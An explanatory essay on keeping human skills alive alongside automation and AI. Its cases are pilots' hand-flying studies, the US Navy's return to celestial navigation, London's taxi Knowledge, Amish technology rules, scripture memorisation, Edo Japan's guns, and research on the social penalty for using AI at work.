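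Voters already depend on parties, newspapers and experts, and democracies have survived a good deal of public ignorance, as a defender of the reserve can point out. This suggests that citizens don't need to master economics or epidemiology, but they do need enough judgement to notice when the people or machines they trust are failing them, and to choose others. The history of crafts can't show how much judgement that takes. Residents at Ise can haul the logs and leave the joinery to a few dozen carpenters because they can see for themselves whether the shrine is standing.

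## Pilots, naval navigators and London taxi drivers

A country may need only a few people who can square a beam by hand, but every airline crew must be able to fly manually if the autopilot fails, so regulators make that skill a condition of the job. The US Navy and London's taxi regulator have likewise required navigators and cab drivers to be able to find their way without satellite navigation.

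Unlike an appeal, such a rule keeps people without the skill out of the job, so those who practise don't lose work to colleagues who skip it. It seems to work best where failure is sudden and serious and one body licenses everyone, and worst where customers can hire unlicensed rivals. This explanation is partly right, but none of the three cases fits it exactly.

### Hand-flying in an automated cockpit

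On a modern airliner, the autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director shows pilots which way to steer on their main display. A flight management computer follows the route the crew enters before departure, and another system warns of faults. Pilots can switch off the autopilot and steer by hand, but if they leave the flight director on, they are still following the computer's instructions.

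Under American rules, pilots can fly alone in good weather after a break of almost two years, but they can't fly on instruments after six months without practice. The stricter limit reflects a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who retested trained pilots after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. Limits like these do little to preserve the skills of a pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

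The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addressed that problem in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), after finding an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasise hand-flying in training. Shackelford's *FAA Issues Safety Alert for Operators Order*, a law firm's note, explains that compliance with alerts of this type is voluntary. In 2022 the FAA issued longer guidance, also advisory, that covers monitoring as well as hand-flying. The binding rules are narrower. Since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand through certain emergencies, including the loss of reliable airspeed readings.

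### What airline pilots forgot

The best evidence on what pilots lose comes from Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a route already programmed into the computer, with less and less help from the automation. To test navigation, they took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons, reading the chart and resetting the equipment as they passed each point. All 16 had learned this method in training, but none still practised it.

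| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Hand control: stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Hand control: stay within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Navigation: set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation: identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation: fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

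Only one pilot got through the navigation test without a significant error. The pilots lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Forgotten procedures don't explain these mistakes, because nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also disabled the fault warnings without telling the pilots and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but five didn't check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 slowed so much that they set off the stall warning. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instruments in their airline's regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues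 suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures.

Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can preserve these skills by actively following what the automation does. Like Bainbridge, though, they doubt that people can keep this up. The study had only 16 pilots, and the link could also mean that weaker pilots are more easily distracted. It also had no earlier results for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

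The study does show a problem with the FAA's advice. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they sometimes switched off the autopilot while leaving the flight director on, but only two ever switched off both. Most were therefore practising hand control, which lasts well, and neglecting the thinking skills that fade. An airline could follow the 2013 alert conscientiously and still have pilots who struggled to navigate without a map display. Casner and colleagues also warn that good hand control depends on thorough initial training, so their reassuring result may not apply to future pilots if airlines cut that training.

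### How the US Navy dropped the sextant and picked it up again

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, stars and planets. A navigator uses a sextant to measure how high a star is above the horizon, notes the exact time, and uses tables to work out a line on the chart that the ship must be on. Two or more of these lines cross at the ship's position. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles of the true position, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015), while GPS is accurate to within yards.

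The Navy gave up celestial navigation in stages. Its training programme at civilian universities stopped teaching the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy followed in 2006, according to Maritime Professional's *USN Cites Modern Threats to (again) Start Teaching Celestial Navigation* (2015), which reprints the Navy's own article. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, reports that in 2006 the Navy also removed celestial navigation from the core skills it expected at sea. The Navy was under no commercial pressure to drop the skill, but decided that electronic navigation was enough.

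Worries about losing GPS led the U.S. Navy to teach officers celestial navigation again. In a war, an enemy could shoot down the satellites or, more likely, jam their signals, according to LAist's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation by the Stars for Officers*. The Navy thought electrical failures and satellite malfunctions were more likely causes of trouble than cyber-attacks. Its head of training also wanted officers to understand the fundamentals rather than follow a screen as some drivers do.

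The Navy restored more training in celestial navigation for officers than for Naval Academy students. In 2011 it brought back training for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface ships, and by 2015 its school in Newport, Rhode Island, was giving officers 26 hours that included practice with a sextant. The Naval Academy resumed teaching the subject in 2015, but gave students only three hours of theory and didn't teach them to use a sextant. One midshipman said in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that learning to use one could take a whole year of classes.

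Training for specialists has continued to grow. The Newport course for ship's navigators grew from four weeks to five in February 2015, according to the U.S. Navy, and now lasts seven. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the commander of the Navy's surface forces now requires every ship crossing open ocean to practise celestial navigation on the way. Quartermasters, the Navy's enlisted navigation specialists, also learn celestial navigation at Great Lakes, Illinois, according to DVIDS's *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026).

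There is little evidence on results. One instructor on the longer Newport course says it raised pass rates among enlisted students by 17%, but this doesn't show how well they navigate at sea. SlashGear's *No Radar Or GPS* describes a more impressive result. In 2022 the assault ship USS Essex sailed about 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego. Its navigators used only sextants, compasses, paper charts and other tools that needed no electricity, and for most of the five days the ship stayed within one nautical mile of its intended position. The exercise was planned, so it doesn't show how a crew would cope with a sudden failure.

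A written rule may also achieve very little. The US Coast Guard required its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, but according to a critical 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, most sextants got more attention during the annual property inventory than from officers on watch. The Navy's order to practise on ocean crossings could prove just as ineffective unless someone checks the results.

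Even if GPS never fails, sextant training may help Navy navigators notice when a display is wrong. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course, says students who start with manual methods learn to look at the electronic chart and think "that doesn't look right". Five of Casner's pilots lacked this habit when they trusted a faulty altimeter without checking the others.

### The Knowledge of London

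In 1865, London introduced an exam called the Knowledge for drivers of horse-drawn cabs, and its taxi drivers still have to pass it. CBS News' *Robotaxis coming to London pose a threat to traditional cabbies* says candidates memorise 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks and businesses. They then sit a series of oral exams called appearances, in which they describe the shortest route between two points the examiner names. Some people try dozens of times before they pass.

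Daniel McBlane qualified as a black cab driver in 2013 after almost four years of study, which he describes in London Loves Business' *Black cab driver reveals London secrets you probably didn't know about*. He learned 320 set routes and the streets around both ends of each one, a total of 640 small areas. In each area he memorised eight to ten places, the one-way streets, and how to leave each place in any direction. He then spent another year and a half studying the map three or four days a week.

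The Navy trains its navigators, but taxi candidates pay for most of their own training. They study unpaid for years, and the initial assessment costs them £225 and the appearances £425, according to *Thousands of drivers face huge new costs for licences and tests* (Reeves, 2026).

The training made London's taxi drivers famous among neuroscientists. In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues at University College London compared brain scans of 16 taxi drivers with those of 50 men who didn't drive taxis. The drivers had a larger posterior hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, and it tended to be larger in those who had driven for longer. A single round of scans can't establish CBS News's claim that these regions "got bigger throughout their careers", because people with an unusual talent for navigation might have been more likely to become taxi drivers and to stay in the job.

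In 2011 Maguire and Katherine Woollett published a better test. They scanned 79 trainees near the start of their studies and most of them again a few years later. The region had grown in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who had never trained. Demanding practice can therefore change an adult's brain, but the study doesn't show that people who rely on satnav lose brain tissue. The training didn't improve memory in general either, since the newly qualified drivers did worse than the others at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. As with memory puzzles and other mental exercises, people mostly got better at what they had practised.

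### Why there are fewer taxi drivers

London had 17,412 licensed taxi drivers in 2023/24, 32% below the peak of 2013/14, according to the *Taxi and private hire action plan 2025* (2025) from Transport for London (TfL), which regulates the trade. By February 2025 the number was 16,816. There were also 107,998 private hire drivers, who work for minicab firms and ride-hailing apps like Uber. The number of licensed taxis has continued to fall, from 14,450 to 13,784 in the year to March 2026, according to Reeves's *London's iconic black cab industry could be 'on brink of collapse'* (2026). The article describes these as drivers, but the figures match TfL's count of vehicles.

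TfL also licenses private hire drivers, but on an easier test. They must show they can plan a route, speak and understand English, and follow rules on safety and equality. Only taxis may pick up people who hail them in the street or wait at a rank, so a driver who passes the Knowledge gains access to a protected market. That access made years of study financially worthwhile when people on the street couldn't easily book a private hire car, but it became worth less once apps made booking almost as quick as hailing.

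The timing suggests that satnav alone did little damage to the taxi trade. It was already common by 2013/14, when the number of taxi drivers peaked. The number fell as ride-hailing grew, because an app could connect a passenger with a minicab driver whose phone also supplied the route. In TfL's research, 65% of people who hadn't used either service in the past year said taxis were too expensive, compared with 43% for private hire vehicles. Some taxi passengers may value the driver's knowledge of London, but many people evidently won't pay much more for it.

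McBlane says he can beat a satnav's estimate by 15 or 20 minutes. He attributes this partly to bus lanes and special taxi routes, many of which are open to taxis but not to minicabs. A minicab driver who had memorised every street in London still couldn't use those, so a taxi's speed is only partial evidence of its driver's skill.

Higher vehicle prices have probably deterred recruits too. A new black cab cost about £47,000 in late 2017, while the cheapest now costs £70,000, or around £100,000 with finance, according to *TfL's Taxi and Private Hire Action Plan 2025*, a letter from the London Assembly's transport committee (Baker, 2025).

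### Reforms and new recruits

In 2025, TfL published a list of every place examiners can ask about, so candidates no longer have to guess what might come up. It also plans to update the official study guide and is considering other ways to modernise the exam. The transport committee wants TfL to explore making the Knowledge more modular, encourage more women and people from varied backgrounds to apply, and set a target for increasing the number of drivers.

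Other measures would help taxi drivers compete without changing the exam. In January 2026 the government stopped London's private hire firms from using a tax scheme that had typically reduced VAT from 20% to about 4% of the fare, according to HM Treasury's *Black cabs backed with fairer tax system* (2026). A draft bill would also introduce stronger national standards and enforcement powers, according to Urban Transport Group's *Taxi and PHV reform* (2026). National standards matter because drivers licensed elsewhere can legally do pre-booked work in London, and TfL says in a Greater London Authority document that this makes local standards hard to enforce.

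There are signs of recovery. Reeves (2025) reports in *Sadiq Khan urged to protect London's black cabs* that applications for the Knowledge had risen by 68.6% to 742 by the end of November 2025, and that the average time to pass had fallen from 5.25 years in 2020 to three. It isn't clear whether candidates are learning more efficiently or have less to learn.

Even this may not be enough to replace the drivers who retire. A taxi-app manager cited in Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* says two-thirds of the drivers are over 50, which is about 11,000 people. If they retire evenly over the next 20 years, London will need roughly 560 new drivers a year to replace them, so about three-quarters of the 742 applicants would have to qualify. In Maguire and Woollett's study, only about half of the trainees qualified.

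### Does licensing explain what survived?

| | Airline pilots | US Navy navigators | London taxi drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | National regulator, partly through voluntary advice | The Navy | TfL |
| Who pays for training in the skill | Often the pilots at first, then their airlines | The Navy | Mostly the candidates |
| Can customers choose someone without it? | No | No customers | Yes |
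| What happened | Hand control lasted better than navigation | The Navy dropped the skill, then restored it | The exam survived, but the number of drivers fell by about a third |

The consequences of failure explain much of the difference between these professions. A passenger whose driver takes a poor route may arrive late and pay a little more, whereas a crew that can't manage without automation may crash. But high stakes are also a reason to use the autopilot as much as possible, since it flies more precisely and has made flying safer. This may be why the FAA encouraged hand-flying without requiring it on ordinary flights. A danger also had little effect on standards until the people setting them found it plausible. The Navy already depended on vulnerable satellites when it dropped celestial navigation in 2006, and it reversed that decision as jamming and hacking came to seem more likely.

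A single authority can stop people who lack the skill from undercutting those who have it, but it can also abolish the training for everyone at once, as the Navy nearly did. In London, TfL licensed both taxi and private hire drivers, but the Knowledge still lost ground because TfL held them to different standards. In theory, TfL could be given the power to require the Knowledge from all 108,000 private hire drivers. Most would probably have to stop work for years or leave the trade, and passengers would pay more for a skill that satnav largely replaces.

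So the decline in the number of taxi drivers isn't necessarily a loss for passengers. Wheelchair users have a strong reason to want taxis to survive, because every London taxi is wheelchair accessible. But accessibility is a requirement for the vehicle, and London could keep it even if it abolished the Knowledge.

Doctors are closer to pilots, since their mistakes can kill and patients can't easily hire someone without a licence. A medical regulator could test doctors every year or two on reading scans without AI. Casner's results suggest that the test should include cases the doctors haven't rehearsed and check whether they notice when a machine is wrong. But most people who might let AI think for them, including voters and parents, don't need a licence for what they do, and few would accept having to get one.

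Licensing also depends on a person doing the job. In September 2026 Uber began carrying London passengers in cars that use self-driving technology from the British company Wayve, with a safety driver in the front seat. Under the current framework, TfL will be able to give or refuse consent for fully driverless taxis when they arrive, but not license or manage them directly. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants a cap on their number. A cap could protect cab drivers' incomes for a while, but the driverless taxis it allowed would still have no driver to learn the Knowledge.

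## Communities that held back from a technology

A religious community can set rules for parts of ordinary life that no licence covers. The Old Order Amish, North American Christians who travel by horse and buggy, have for generations limited their use of cars, telephones and computers, both at home and at work. Most of their children choose to stay in the community.

### How an Amish district decides

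The Amish have no national leadership. Each district, a congregation of a few dozen households at most, keeps its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which are usually unwritten. Members review them twice a year before communion, as Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the district, though he can delay a vote or overlook a quiet breach. Anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. In practice, districts often decide by trial and error. Someone starts using a device, the neighbours watch for some months, and the district either lets the person continue or asks them to stop.

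Members judge a device more by its effect on the community than by its efficiency. They object to cars because they expect families who own them to drive off in different directions and lead separate lives, not because they think a car is wicked in itself. They object to mains electricity because a house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, so its owner has in effect already accepted them all. With batteries or bottled gas, each new appliance needs a separate decision.

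The Amish also distinguish between using a thing and owning it. A man may pay a non-Amish driver to take him somewhere but may not own a car. Outsiders often see this as hypocrisy, but Nolt's explanation is that someone who hires a driver gives up control and remains indebted to another person. He says the main danger the Amish see in technology is that it makes individuals "self-reliant and independent".

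The Amish restrict machines so that people will go on needing one another. This is almost the reverse of Russell's worry, since he wants a culture that prizes autonomy. The Amish example shows that a community can limit a technology, but it is little evidence that valuing autonomy would be enough to do so.

### A century of arguing about telephones

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and collectively disconnected them in 1910, after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, and businesses gradually moved their phones closer to their workshops. In the early 1990s, Amish builders began using mobile phones because new housing sites had no landlines yet.

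The Amish might have generally accepted mobile phones that only made calls. Opposition grew once the phones could also send messages, take pictures and go online. In 2014 an Amish businessman told a group of young people in Lancaster that nobody makes consistently good choices alone, and that a private screen cuts people off from the advice of others. Some Amish districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania have since adopted a wireless box that connects a cordless phone to the mobile network but can't send texts or go online, and members who had mobile phones gave them up.

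In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a similar device, the black-box phone, from her three years of research in Amish settlements. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, is awkward to carry and lets everyone nearby hear the call. About 100 construction crews left one settlement each day and needed to phone home. Ministers hoped that a shared phone would make personal ones unnecessary. This is a structural measure because it makes private use difficult instead of just asking people to resist it.

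Enforcement is looser than the rules suggest. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. According to *Tech-savvy Amish*, Anabaptist World's review of her book, ministers preach against phones and the internet but do little to stop members who own businesses from using them. Ems sees this as leaving members room for personal judgement. It also suggests that even the Amish find rules hardest to keep when breaking them brings in customers.

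### Who stays, and at what price

About 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). At least 85% of their children join the church as young adults. Very few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families. If a couple has five children, about four will stay, which is enough to double the population in a generation. If Amish couples had two children each, the same retention rate would shrink the community by about 15% a generation.

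The retention rate is also an uncertain measure of contentment, because leaving is difficult. Old Order rules forbid members to attend high school or college, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. In 1972 the US Supreme Court upheld Amish parents' right to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A young adult who leaves must look for work with about eight years of formal education. Someone who leaves after baptism may also face shunning, which Ems says can be devastating.

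The Amish have clearly kept doing physical work. *Physical activity in an Old Order Amish community* (2004) reports a week of pedometer readings from 98 adults in a farming settlement in Ontario. The men averaged about 18,000 steps a day and the women 14,196. The men also reported ten hours of vigorous activity a week, and none of them was obese, compared with 9% of the women. Farming probably explains much of this. In Appalachian Ohio, Amish men averaged about 11,400 steps a day, against 7,600 for their non-Amish neighbours. Amish farmers there took about 15,300, and Amish men in other jobs about 10,700. Among women in Ohio, the difference between Amish and non-Amish could have been due to chance.

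Nobody had to urge Amish farmers to exercise, because they had turned down the machines that would have done the work. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* suggests that minds may respond in the same way as bodies, but the Amish are a poor test of this. They have kept hard physical work but refused advanced schooling, which is how most other people get their hardest mental practice.

The Amish way of life also relies on people who live differently. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* notes that the Amish readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some farm equipment, which others have to manufacture. They hire outsiders to drive them and sell furniture and buildings to outsiders. They refuse military service and leave the country's defence to others. There is nothing shameful in this, but a whole country couldn't live this way unless another country filled these roles.

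### Chatbots by telephone

AI has already reached Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) opens with Daniel Wengerd, a minister who used a chatbot to help write a Valentine to his wife. She noticed it didn't sound like him. Wengerd had helped his congregation decide to bar smartphones and social media but allow flip phones and filtered internet access.

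Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells how Lewis Wengerd, 21, needed to research an excavating machine when he had no computer to hand. His church bans smartphones, so he called ChatGPT from his flip phone. Because the ban applied to a device, it didn't block a service that anyone can reach from an ordinary telephone.

The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that under 10% of those online have tried generative AI, which would mean at most 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000. Those who have tried it mostly want it for business. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré quotes Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company employs about 30 people, as saying he would "have to shut my doors" if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Wengerd's 19-year-old cousin John likes that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions.

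Restricting AI to the workplace protects evenings and family life, which is what the Amish want, but it does less to prevent enfeeblement. An office worker who has a chatbot draft every contract may forget how to draft one without any harm to the community, and the usual Amish way of judging a technology would not reveal this loss.

The same telephone services alarmed strictly Orthodox rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey. Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction* reports that in Israel, a rabbis' committee runs a telephone authority that can block forbidden numbers. The American rabbis have no such body, so they arranged a day of prayer and urged people not to use the services.

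### Scripture by heart

People who memorise scripture have kept up a demanding skill without rejecting the technology that replaced it. Teachers passed on the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, by voice for many centuries before anyone wrote them down. The full text is now in print, but some Brahmin families still send their sons to a teacher to learn a Veda by ear. The pupil repeats each phrase until the words, pitch and vowel lengths match the teacher's, and the full training often takes eight years or more.

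Advanced pupils also recite the text in patterns that expose mistakes. For a line of four words, A B C D, three of the patterns begin like this:

- ***Krama* ("step"):** AB, BC, CD.
- ***Jata* ("braid"):** AB BA AB, BC CB BC, CD DC CD.
- ***Ghana* ("dense"):** AB BA ABC CBA ABC, BC CB BCD DCB BCD.

In the *ghana* pattern, a word in the middle of a long line comes up thirteen times, in forward and reverse order and next to different words. Sanskrit sounds often change where two words meet, so a wrong word also disrupts the sounds where it meets its neighbours. The repetition makes it very hard to drop or swap a word without anyone hearing the mistake, though it adds no meaning.

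Vedic reciters earn respect, titles and fees for performing rituals, and the Indian government supports some teachers and pupils, but the tradition has still shrunk. When UNESCO recognised Vedic chanting as intangible heritage, it counted thirteen surviving branches of recitation out of more than a thousand. The larger number comes from ancient tradition, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Memorising the Quran is far more common. The text has about 77,000 Arabic words, and a child studying full-time often takes two to five years to learn it. In many schools, pupils learn a new passage each day, review those from recent days and revise an older portion in rotation. A teacher listens and stops them at each mistake. Advanced students can earn an *ijazah*, a licence that lists the chain of teachers back to the Prophet Muhammad. In many mosques, the prayer leader recites the whole Quran over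 the nights of Ramadan while another memoriser stands behind him to correct slips, so anyone who takes on this role is tested in public every year.

Someone who has memorised the whole Quran gains the title *hafiz* (*hafiza* for a woman). In Islamic tradition, memorisers and their parents receive honour in the next life, and international competitions offer large cash prizes. Nobody has a reliable count of the world's memorisers, and the often-repeated estimates in the millions are not based on a census.

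Quranic memorisation may have lasted better than Vedic memorisation partly because it is open to any Muslim, girl or boy, whereas Vedic training traditionally excluded women and most castes. Ramadan also creates a need for reciters in mosques worldwide. In both traditions, reciting is an act of worship that a book or recording can't perform for someone, so memorisers can practise with printed texts and phone apps without making their own effort pointless. However, many of them don't speak Arabic or understand much Sanskrit. They have preserved exact recall, which is impressive but doesn't train anyone to judge whether a statement is true.

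### Did Japan give up the gun?

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan adopted firearms in the sixteenth century, became very good at making them and then went back to the sword. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary that year, the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for over 200 years, until the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived. Perrin concluded that people can control a technology and needn't use everything they invent.

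Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up the gun and returned to the sword, as Enomoto (2018) shows in *Giving Up the Gun?*. If the claim were true, Japan would be an excellent precedent for choosing skill over an easier machine, because a peasant could learn to fire a matchlock much faster than a warrior could master the sword. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to surrender their weapons in 1588, but his officials were mainly after swords, which marked a warrior's rank. In 1633 one lord ordered ordinary peasants to carry short swords and fined those who didn't.

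Guns remained common in the Japanese countryside. Peasants in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000, while its warriors had 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to keep boar and deer off their crops. By one estimate, 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the Edo period (1603–1867).

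Both accounts are compatible with a more modest story. The government controlled much of the gunmaking trade and restricted foreign contact. After it crushed a large uprising in 1638, Japan had no major war for two centuries. Military firearms developed slowly because there was little use for them, and farmers used their guns mostly as farm tools. Perry's warships ended this security in 1853, and Japan soon rearmed with modern guns. A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (*A Giant Step Back*, 1979) already doubted that an episode from a feudal, closed country at peace could prove Perrin's general point.

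Perrin's version still matters because people have drawn lessons from it. Enomoto describes a 2012 chapter in which the researcher Michael Ashkenazi credits Japan's supposed success partly to an ethos that made guns seem unmanly and dishonourable, and recommends building a similar ethos elsewhere. When people had little reason to do something, it is easy to credit their restraint to an ideal that condemned it.

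### What an open society could copy

These communities share some conditions that made restraint or practice easier to keep up.

| | Amish districts | Scripture reciters | Edo-period Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Humility and mutual dependence | Recitation is worship | Warriors rank above commoners |
| Visible membership | Plain dress, horse and buggy | Public recitation, titles | A warrior's two swords |
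| Price for leaving | Shunning, little schooling | Usually some loss of standing | Leaving the country was a capital crime |
| Shelter from rivals | Partial, and weakest in business | A machine can't take over the role | Peace and restricted trade |

These communities' beliefs would be hard to borrow just for their side effects. Refusing tractors keeps Amish farmers fit and learning the Quran improves a child's memory, but these benefits are by-products of something they care about more. People urged to stay capable in an age of AI would have to value the by-product directly, and none of these communities shows that this works.

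AI use is also harder for a district to see than a car in a member's yard, because a letter doesn't show who wrote it. People could make some of this use visible by doing more work in front of each other, as reciters do, though that suits a debate or an oral examination better than a tax return.

Of these conditions, making it hard to leave is the one an open society has most reason to reject. Limiting children's schooling to protect human competence would be perverse. A club or college can expel members who break its rules. That penalty is much milder, because they lose only their membership, but it also holds fewer people. Shelter from rivals is difficult to secure. Ian Wengerd belongs to one of the most cautious communities in America and still says he can't compete without computers, and a country that restricted military AI alone might be as exposed as Japan was in 1853.

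Amish decision-making is easier to copy than the conditions that hold Amish communities together. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) introduces an essay in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman calls for an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what people want AI to do and what they lose by using it. After Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a writer for Front Porch Republic also wondered what the Amish would do, in *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026). Ems doesn't think anyone could copy the whole Amish model, but she recommends that people decide together how to use AI.

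A school, a hospital department or a family could hold back from a technology without sharing a religion. It could try a tool for a few months, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep it, and allow it in some places but not others. It would also have to test its members now and then to see whether they can still do the work with the tool off.

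## Prestige and labels for work done without AI

Someone who memorises the Quran earns a title and the respect of people who hear them recite. An accountant who can still do her job without a chatbot gets no title, but she may have an advantage because many people think less of colleagues who use AI. If that attitude is strong and lasts, it could achieve some of what Russell wants from a cultural movement.

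### How people judge colleagues who use AI

The best-known evidence comes from four experiments that Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran with 4,439 participants for *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to admit which tool they had used. Their fears seemed justified in the second experiment, in which 1,215 participants read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Since other kinds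 of help didn't carry the same stigma, participants seem to have been penalising AI use rather than honouring unaided work.

In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users. The last experiment asked 1,006 people how well candidates suited a particular job. AI users were judged less suited to manual tasks such as handwriting notes, but the penalty disappeared for a digital task like sending personalised emails, where they even seemed slightly better suited. All these participants judged strangers from a few lines of text. Jessica Reif told Dolan that the penalty may be weaker between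 people who know each other.

AI use can also reduce pay. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, ran 11 studies with 3,846 participants. In the first, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour to make an advertisement. They offered $47 on average when nobody mentioned AI and $33, about 30% less, when the designer was going to use it. The effect persisted when participants knew the finished work was equally good, and when real gig workers' pay was at stake. Participants thought workers who used AI deserved less credit.

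Disapproval of this kind can change behaviour without any rule. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when others could see how much they used it. They had reason to, because evaluators penalised them slightly more for using three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. But the workers also performed worse, so a patient or client might prefer that workers' AI use stay private.

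### Is the penalty fading?

People who disclose using AI are also trusted less. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened even when people had used AI only for proofreading. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear, and Schilke and Reimann expected it to persist as AI spread.

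Studies of software engineers give reason to doubt that forecast. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. However, the penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI, and only 41% of the engineers at the company studied had adopted it.

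Butler and colleagues then ran a similar test at Microsoft in late 2025. Of the 447 engineers who took part, 97.8% used AI to write code. Each reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned notes saying whether the author was junior or senior and whether they had used AI. The AI note had no detectable effect on ratings, and the results rule out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. The engineers gave identical code lower ratings when they thought a junior colleague had written it. Some may have overlooked the AI note, which wasn't highlighted, and Microsoft's staff are not typical because the company sells AI coding tools.

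None of these studies followed the same people over time, so people who already approve of AI may be quicker to adopt it, without adoption changing anyone's mind. That explanation is harder to believe at a company where nearly everyone uses AI. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian, in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI, even when the work was of the same quality. The size of this penalty depended on the organisation's culture.

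This weakens the hope that prestige will protect unaided skill. The disapproval seems to come mainly from people who don't use AI, and they are becoming less common. Kim and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of workers who regularly used generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that once AI is standard, colleagues learn less from knowing who uses it and pay more attention to what people produce with it.

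### Effort, quality and who made it

People may rate AI-assisted work lower because they expect it to be worse, or because they value human effort whatever the result. Reif's hiring managers, who had money at stake, were probably acting at least partly on expectations about quality. Those expectations should weaken as AI improves. A taste for human effort could last much longer, as it has in chess, where people know that engines play better.

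Experiments with art suggest that this taste is real. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people liked the same paintings less and found them less beautiful, profound and valuable when the label credited AI instead of a person. Ratings fell even when participants said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. They also fell when people first rated an image without knowing its origin and then learned that AI had made it. Researchers have found similar effects with music and with belief in news headlines.

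Studies without labels are harder to interpret. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that the more strongly people believed AI had made a picture, the less they liked it. But disliking a picture may also make people suspect AI, since *Beauty Is Human* finds that when people love an AI-generated picture, they tend to think a human made it.

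In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They didn't have to spend any money to say so, so the figure gives little idea of what they would spend in a shop.

The taste also applies only to certain kinds of work. Research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, summarised in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people who use AI for social tasks come across as caring less about the task and what it represents. Using AI to write code or organise a schedule attracted far less criticism.

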